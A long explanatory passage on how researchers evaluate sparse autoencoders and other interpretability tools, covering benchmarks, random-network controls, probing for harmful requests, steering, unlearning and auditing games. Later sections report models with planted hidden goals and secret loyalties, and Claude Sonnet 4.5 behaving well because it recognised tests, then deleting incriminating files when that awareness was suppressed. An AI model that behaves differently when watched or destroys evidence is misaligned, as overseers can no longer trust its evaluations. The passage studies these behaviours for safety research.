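The number is misleadingly high because zeroing a whole layer ruins the model's predictions. A loss of 12.0 is about as bad as guessing at random among 160,000 tokens, so almost anything looks close to perfect by comparison. A different, much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 would score 90% on the same formula without explaining anything about the first model.

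The same gap looks much larger when you measure it by the computing power needed to train a model with a loss of 2.5. Loss falls slowly as developers use more computing power. Suppose that in this range a tenfold increase lowers it by 0.25 (another illustrative figure). The model with the SAE inserted is then only as good as one trained with 1% of the original computing power, even though the earlier measure suggests that the SAE misses only 5% of what the model does.

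Real SAEs show the same contrast. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They considered the comparison by computing power more natural and gave the 98.2% in a footnote. Both figures are for one SAE in one layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several SAEs, and their errors could build up.

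Researchers who reported loss recovered defended it only mildly. Conmy, who helped create the Gated SAE, wrote in an online comment that the team had used replacing the activations with zeros as the baseline mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and also because it was a little easier to explain than replacing them with their average. The updated paper gave the raw losses so that readers could rescale them as they liked. Conmy thought the computing-power measure was useful but demanding, because it requires knowing how well smaller models perform.

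A better defence of SAEs is that lost computing power does not necessarily mean lost usefulness. An SAE might lose most of a model's information about obscure facts but still contain a clear feature for lying, which would help someone looking for dishonest models. On this view neither percentage matters much, and researchers should find out what SAEs help people do. That seems right, but it also means years of improvement in either percentage would be weak evidence of progress towards finding dangerous flaws.

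### Looking for features that researchers planted

Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so one way to test SAEs is to make artificial activations from known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody can do with a real model.

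In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, the score researchers would normally compare. But the TopK SAE found 43% of the true features, while the other three found only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

The contrast was even greater when every feature was equally common. TopK found 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, a close variant, found 3 out of 3,200 and had an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK's success shows that the test was possible to pass.

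These percentages don't carry over to real language models. Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, while real concepts come in families and tend to occur together. They argue that more realistic data would only make the test harder. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, even if the data is unrealistic. The bias towards common features is the most worrying part for a search for dangerous flaws, because a model that deceives people only in unusual situations would rarely use the relevant features.

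### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were restricted in what they could learn during training. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely decided which text would activate each feature. In the third, the decoder's directions started out random and could move only a limited distance. If the usual scores depend on learning the right features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

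They won narrowly or not at all. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on the automated rating against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on recognising a concept from a single feature. On editing facts they were slightly ahead, at 0.73 against 0.72. (A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.)

However, the third version, which accounts for the close results on ratings and editing, is less random than it sounds, because its directions still had plenty of room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can give a direction a similarity of 0.6 with an originally unrelated feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of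 about 0.02.

The versions with fully fixed parts did worse. With about 160 active features, they explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE. They were also clearly worse at editing facts. The exception was recognising a concept from one feature, where an SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries, some will match any given concept by chance.

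So the scores reflect some learning, but less than people assumed. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend using the handicapped versions as a routine baseline. If a new design beat those versions by a wide margin, that would be better evidence that it had found real features.

### Random networks and a dead salmon

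A different control randomizes the network that the SAE is supposed to explain, instead of the SAE itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), and on copies of those models with random parameters. The random copies have no learned concepts for an SAE to find.

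In many settings, the automated ratings and reconstruction scores were similar for the trained and random networks. Ratings fell to about chance only in a separate control, where the researchers kept the trained model but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. This suggests that random networks scored similarly to trained ones because they still respond to the same word in much the same way each time, which lets an SAE find features for individual words. Those features are real and easy to describe, but they reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

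Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by counting how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as you would expect of more abstract concepts, but in random networks they did not. The researchers conclude that the usual scores are "useful but insufficient proxies".

Heap and colleagues also note that Anthropic researchers tried a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer network, and the automated ratings did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap's team found the same gap in ratings in its smallest models, but the gap narrowed in the larger ones. Passing the check on a tiny network therefore gave little assurance about the models that researchers went on to study.

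*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that controls of this kind should be standard. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 spots with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce about 50 false alarms on average.

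The proposed test for neural networks applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the original. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one. If none of 100 copies does as well, the p-value is about 0.01, which is good evidence that training made a difference. Even with 20 copies, it can fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

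The paper applies this to linear probes. One experiment used probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, based on the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. But in a third experiment, on predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, probes on the final layers of a small Pythia model clearly did better than probes on its randomised copies.

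A network can fail the test and still contain the information. For example, a probe can recognise a bad review by the word "awful", which can be detected even in a random network. The test measures how much the trained network adds beyond a random one, and that evidence is needed to support a claim about the trained network's computations.

The paper calls this control "a low bar" because it leaves open the problem of incompatible explanations. The control is not meant for exploratory work, where researchers are looking for ideas to test later. Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics, but the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, have been statistical.

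### Do more readable features steer better?

An automated rating might predict whether an SAE is useful, even if it does not prove that a feature is real. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). They trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an automated rating and a steering score.

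For the steering score, they steered the model with a feature while it answered ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for still following the request and for reading fluently. They combined the three scores so that a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

The ratings and steering scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. In a random pair of the SAEs, the one with the better rating is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features and disappeared among those with several hundred.

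Many features hardly affect a model's output, which could have weakened the link. Wang and colleagues therefore picked the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. But the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from no link.

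Wang and colleagues' comparison shows that an SAE's average interpretability rating is a poor guide to how well its best features steer. They also infer that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features, which their comparison does not establish. They recalculated the steering scores for the chosen features but kept each SAE's average rating, so they did not show whether the chosen features were easy or hard to describe.

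They also defend the descriptions, because they expect readable features to help with uses other than steering, such as filtering training data. They object only to choosing SAEs by the rating alone.

### Which scores survive an audit

By 2026 researchers had begun to test the replacements too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in *SAEBench*, including some introduced to get beyond reconstruction. Two of the six failed badly. One measures how well an SAE can remove a false association, such as the idea that all doctors are men, and the other whether it can disable one concept without damaging similar ones. At some settings, scores on both tests fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, the first test also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained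 SAEs.

Another test, sparse probing, did much better. It measures how well a handful of an SAE's features can identify a concept. On the artificial data, SAEs that came closer to the true features usually scored higher, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the concepts they could be expected to learn.

This can be true even though a random dictionary matched an ordinary one on the same kind of test. A test can put trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still be too easy to prove that any of them has found the right features. Chanin's own results suggest this, since nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on the simplest concepts, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

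The audit also helps explain why the field relied on reconstruction for so long. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, three times each, to see which scores could distinguish them. Only 7 of 34 scores did so with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Researchers improve SAEs mostly through small changes, and reconstruction scores showed those changes most clearly.

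Chanin thinks better tests are possible and recommends using many more data sets. The most reliable test in the audit is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of the original 5. It grew out of the study by Subhash and Josh, who had assembled the 113 data sets to find out whether SAEs would do a practical job better than the ordinary tools.

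## What happened when the methods were tried on tasks other people care about?

When Subhash and Josh tried SAEs on their 113 data sets, ordinary tools did at least as well on average. In 2024 and 2025, other researchers reported similarly disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful requests, steer models and remove dangerous knowledge. SAEs were more useful when nobody knew in advance what to look for, although simple methods later did well on some of those tasks too.

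### Google DeepMind's prediction

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and might suit SAEs. They chose detecting when a user asks a language model to do something harmful, and published the results in March 2025.

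The usual tool for this is a linear probe. This kind of probe is "dense", meaning it uses every number in the activations, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. For instance, if the harmful requests in the training set happened to be shorter than the harmless ones, the probe might partly learn to detect short requests. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE features. If those features represented concepts such as danger and violence, the probe would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The team therefore predicted that sparse probes would do better than dense ones on unfamiliar requests, though not on familiar ones.

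They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 more from the same sources. Another 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples came from different collections and disguised the harmful requests in ways that did not appear in the training data. Some of the harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous-sounding text. All the probes read activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

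Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the familiar examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

Probes that used only one SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training examples, so no single feature represented harmful intent. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped, but closed only about half the gap. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on familiar requests but, contrary to the team's prediction, were distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

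Twenty features may have been too few. To check whether the SAE itself was losing information, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored 0.0018 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, a drop more than 25 times as large. The SAE had discarded relevant information, and tests on familiar requests alone would barely have shown it.

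The experiment refuted the prediction but did not show why it was wrong. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, especially as it depends on the values of whoever labels the examples. The SAE may have blurred the right concepts or missed them. It may also have had features for accidental patterns in the data, which a sparse probe could then learn as easily as a dense one. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of these causes, and in hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won. They did not consider the result decisive on its own, but it and the studies below led the team to cut back on SAE research.

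### Gains that vanished

Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues used 113 data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) because a single task may suit a method badly. In each data set, the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

With plenty of clean examples, an ordinary probe can learn the right answer anyway, so the researchers also created four conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage:

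- Few examples: they trained probes on as few as two.
- Unbalanced examples: as few as 5% had one of the two answers.
- Wrong labels: they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- Changed texts: for eight of the data sets, they tested the probes on altered texts, such as translations.

If you try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test, luck alone can make SAEs look good. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating an engineer who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each data set, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on separate validation examples and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. Any improvement in the test score would be the benefit of having SAEs available.

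With plentiful data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average score fell slightly. With few or unbalanced examples, adding SAEs made no meaningful difference on average. When the labels were wrong or the texts changed, the validation examples were no longer reliable for choosing a probe, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with an ordinary linear probe and found that the SAE probe did not outperform it in either condition.

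A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on a data set that tested for the phrase "living room" in sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Someone who had seen only the English results could easily have thought that the feature stood for the concept of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic report that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Anthropic's SAE probes had used every token of a prompt, while their own had used only the last. SAE probes won on 2.2% of data sets when they used only the last token and on 19.6% when they could use every token. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When the researchers built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

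Subhash and Josh write that they repeatedly got a promising result for SAEs, tried hard to find a strong baseline, and saw the improvement disappear, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". SAE probes might still improve with more tuning, but so might the baselines, and Kantamneni and colleagues argue that researchers should put equal effort into both. They also point out that probing is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are.

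### Steering and unlearning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting concepts in text and of steering a model towards them. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
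| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

LoRA is a form of extra training that takes little compute. The "difference of averages" is the average activation vector on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

Telling the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with an SAE feature. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than SAEs at steering, so detecting a concept doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAEs' poor scores on the automated descriptions of their features, which tend to cover particular words instead of broader ideas. If a feature's description is wrong, steering with it won't produce the concept described.

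Later work partly supports this excuse. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed that the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that make a model write about it. When they strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school". They therefore kept only features that, when amplified, made related words more likely. With this filter, their SAEs on the larger Gemma model scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. But their SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so the filter explains only part of the improvement. LoRA scored about 0.6 in both layers and prompting about 1.07.

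In 2026 researchers slightly narrowed the gap between SAEs and other steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named features using the tags that people attach to questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With tags from several of the sites, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result applies to concepts that an SAE has captured well, which may not include the one a user wants. Their method also needs labelled examples, unlike Arad and colleagues' filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most closely correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

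Prompting is a fair baseline for steering when someone wants a poem about baseball, since they would type the request anyway. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. The case for steering is stronger where instructions don't work, or where researchers want to test whether a feature does what its description says.

The aim of unlearning is to make a model forget something dangerous without damaging the rest of its knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used only questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four answers, which mostly excludes lucky guesses. In their case study, switching off a relevant feature had no noticeable effect, so they had to push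 features to negative values.

An existing fine-tuning method could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as geography, but seemed to do less to its predictions of ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar or larger overall, and that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would need to change substantially. Other researchers have since defended a version of the approach in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

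### Did labels give probes an unfair advantage?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's results objected that a linear probe trained on labelled examples of harmful intent is bound to detect harmful intent well as the labels define it. An SAE learns without labels, so it might find a slightly different concept that the model actually uses, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. That concept could be more important to understand for interpretability, but an SAE probe would score lower for using it. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict model behavior, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

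The objection has some force. In *AxBench*, using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed most of the gap with linear probes. But counting words did almost as well, at 0.914. And in the Google DeepMind and Kantamneni experiments, the researchers did use labels to choose the SAE probes' features and set their weights. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried conditions in which labels were scarce or often wrong, and SAEs still didn't outperform the other methods. The SAE probes were still limited to what the SAE had already learned, but that limit also applies to anyone who relies on SAEs to detect harmful requests.

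Marks, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the Google DeepMind experiment. Even a flawless SAE might not help probes generalise, because classifiers built from a few sensible concepts may not generalise better. If so, the result shows a limit of interpretability for this kind of task and reveals little about SAEs in particular. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that if usefulness is the reason to work on SAEs, they have to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

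These positions are compatible. The experiment gives an engineer good reason to use a linear probe, but it doesn't show whether SAE features match the concepts inside the model. It also doesn't show how to find a flaw that nobody has thought of, since nobody can label examples of it. Google DeepMind came to a similar view, that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things, but that people who already know what they want to study should build a data set for it. For discovery, SAEs should be compared with other ways of finding where to look, such as reading or searching the data.

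### Finding what nobody had labelled

Google DeepMind's team made one such discovery in an early version of its own experiment, when one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The researchers removed accidental differences like this before comparing the probes, so SAEs contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

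Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two public data sets in the same way. In one, a feature that responds mostly to punctuation scored 0.82 at distinguishing human writing from AI writing. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

The other was CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences where it did so did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On sentences with apparently wrong labels, the SAE feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

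Here too, a baseline could find the same flaws as SAEs. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have revealed the same flaw. An ordinary probe also picked out the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. SAEs were still more convenient, because a public website already describes many features. They can also reveal several flaws at once, while a single probe may show only the most obvious one. Subhash and Josh suggest measuring this advantage by giving people a lot of interpretability work to do in a short time.

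In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, which is a more demanding test of discovery. It resembled the exercise Amodei described, and the planted flaw was a hidden goal. Investigators had to learn something they didn't already know to succeed. The organisers knew the answer, so they could tell clearly if an investigation failed. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the proven uses of SAEs.

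Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline in the game, and concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. The SAEs still succeeded, but this makes their success weaker evidence that anyone needs them. Developers can search the training data because they have them, but an outside auditor may be given access only to the model.

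Marks gives a similar example from earlier work on a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. Researchers used SAE features to remove the gender information, without needing labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks still expects interpretability to help with concepts that are harder to isolate, such as whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe, which no list of words would separate.

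In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the hidden-goal challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, and the agent succeeded. In one investigation, it used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks. But because the agent had several kinds of tool, its success does not show how much each one contributed.

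In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. They then gave an agent different sets of tools for finding these behaviours. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that don't look inside the model. The most effective of these had other language models write varied prompts for the agent. Some tools worked well on their own but did not help the agent, so a human expert might get more out of them.

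This seriously challenges the idea that interpretability has a clear advantage in discovery. It doesn't rule the idea out, because success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models, and all the flaws were planted.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it was being watched.

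Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this evaluation awareness by steering. They took pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they presented a situation as real. In Hua's example, one prompt calls what follows a fictional scenario and the other calls it a real one. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's gives a vector that should mostly represent the difference between fiction and reality. The researchers used such vectors to push the model's activations away from "this is a test" while it responded.

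According to Google DeepMind, this raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a scenario in which the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance check. The model refused without steering but deleted the files when steered. Its refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that evaluation awareness can affect a model's behaviour without showing in its response.

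The size of the effect depended heavily on the test. On 50 prompts that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to sabotage research, the model without steering mentioned being tested every time and never misbehaved. Steering raised the rate of misbehaviour to only a few per cent, which could be a single case. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Even with the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, so at least some of its improvement was probably genuine.

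Steering might also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model's reasoning, or by suppressing some of its tendency to behave ethically along with its evaluation awareness. To check for general damage, Anthropic steered with random SAE features at the same strength. In long simulated conversations, suppressing evaluation awareness had clearly larger effects at its strongest than the random features did. The 8% is therefore a good reason to distrust the original 0%, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

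SAEs also contributed to this success. Anthropic compared versions of the model from different stages of training and found that an SAE feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on test prompts. Suppressing either this feature or a vector for fiction versus reality made several kinds of concerning behaviour more common in the long conversations. An SAE therefore helped show what had changed during training, but a simple vector was enough to suppress evaluation awareness once researchers knew to look for it.

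Two studies from November 2026 suggest that simple vectors are not always the best way to reduce signs that a model thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a model that produces a telltale marker more often when it appears to be in a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker and worked better than vectors. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, a contrastive vector reduced how often a model mentioned being tested from 14% to 11% on one benchmark, a difference that could be due to chance, while changing selected neurons reduced it to 1.5%.

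Prompting takes less effort than changing the activations, but it works only if the model treats the prompt as true. In the study with the marker, telling the model that it had been deployed was much less effective than telling it that it wasn't being evaluated, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Changing the activations doesn't have this limitation, so it may still be useful with models that have learned to disregard such prompts.

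## Was the evidence that set the field's direction ever checked?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed a network's own neurons were too muddled to interpret. That belief rested on a few striking examples from an image model, a theory that explained them, and some very low scores for neurons in language models. In October 2026, one of the people who found the most important example announced that he had misread it.

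### A car among the dogs

The examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one of its neurons, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things.

In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to explain why such neurons exist, and they published it with colleagues in the 2020 paper "Zoom In". The network had a clear car feature, but in a later layer that feature seemed to be spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was saving space by storing the car feature as a pattern across those neurons, and that later neurons could recover it.

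Anthropic (2022) then used toy networks to study when neurons match single concepts. The small network described earlier, which stores French, cooking and questions in two neurons, shows why overlapping concepts can help. When a message contains only one of the concepts, the readings for the other two are negative. Replacing negative readings with zero removes these errors, so the network can store the third concept without adding error as long as only one concept occurs at a time. Overlap is therefore useful in a network that has to represent many rare concepts.

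The argument for using SAEs was that if real networks do this, which concepts share a neuron is almost arbitrary, so studying neurons one by one won't reveal much.

Two sets of ratings from 2023 seemed to settle the matter. Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

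These ratings tested the neurons and the rating tools together, so a neuron can score badly either because it has no clear meaning or because the tool describes it badly.

A polysemantic neuron also isn't necessarily a sign of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. In the simplest, the network has no more concepts than neurons, but the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, in a network with two neurons, French could be stored as (0.7, 0.7) and cooking as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both and looks polysemantic, but the two directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other.

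Some of the evidence for superposition did not depend on the car circuit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models. It found that early layers used combinations of neurons to hold many features in superposition, but middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to single higher-level features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original image model. The SAEs revealed curve detectors that nobody had found among the neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

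### Reading the circuit again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability tools company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the car circuit lacks the step that would make it superposition, because no later neuron reads the pattern back out. He adds that it is the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. A single published example would refute this last claim.

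Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology press, reports the essay's account of what the "dog" neurons do instead. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and cut connections. They concluded that the neurons respond to symmetrical things facing the camera. These include cars seen from the front, which is why the car feature activates the neurons. Later layers use the information to recognise both cars and dogs.

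Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on feature visualisation, in which a program generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included far more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to turn into dogs. Cammarata also says that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including fox faces and flames, and that round shapes suppress it.

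Cammarata is retracting his own famous result, which counts in his favour. But almost any two things have something in common if you look for it afterwards, so the new descriptions need to make predictions. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to an open pair of scissors, and people who have never seen the neuron should be able to pick out which new images will activate it.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but used architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed for different reasons, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars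 in general, while larger networks had several for particular kinds of car.

Leiphone reports that in the harshest test he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, that should have happened here. Instead, each of the 10 neurons had a clear but broader role. One detected curves at angles that 10 separate detectors had previously covered.

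This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always make concepts overlap. It is weaker evidence against the toy models, because they favour overlap only when concepts are rare, and curves and circles are common in photographs. The retrained last layer also belongs to a different network. Its clarity shows that image models can be legible, but is little evidence of whether a given language model is.

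### Nine in ten neurons

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because the two can mean different things. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata warns that the exact percentage depends on where you set the thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Each neuron has one job if you count only strong activations, but may have several if you include weak ones. He calls the percentage a broad pointer and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without a number.

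"Related" is also a loose term. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is convincing if the neuron learned these in that order, which researchers can check by saving copies of the network during training. Without such copies, a chain of small steps could connect almost any two concepts. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that goes from rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of dogs in a field. A useful control would be to give raters random pairs of concepts and see how often they find a connection.

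Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. It first lists what would have counted against neurons: they rarely have identifiable roles, no short description covers what activates them, or descriptions can't predict their activity. The paper sets no numerical threshold for any of these, but each could have turned out to be true.

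The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are grouped into "experts" and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.0 would become about 2.06, which would lower the probability of the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

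They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

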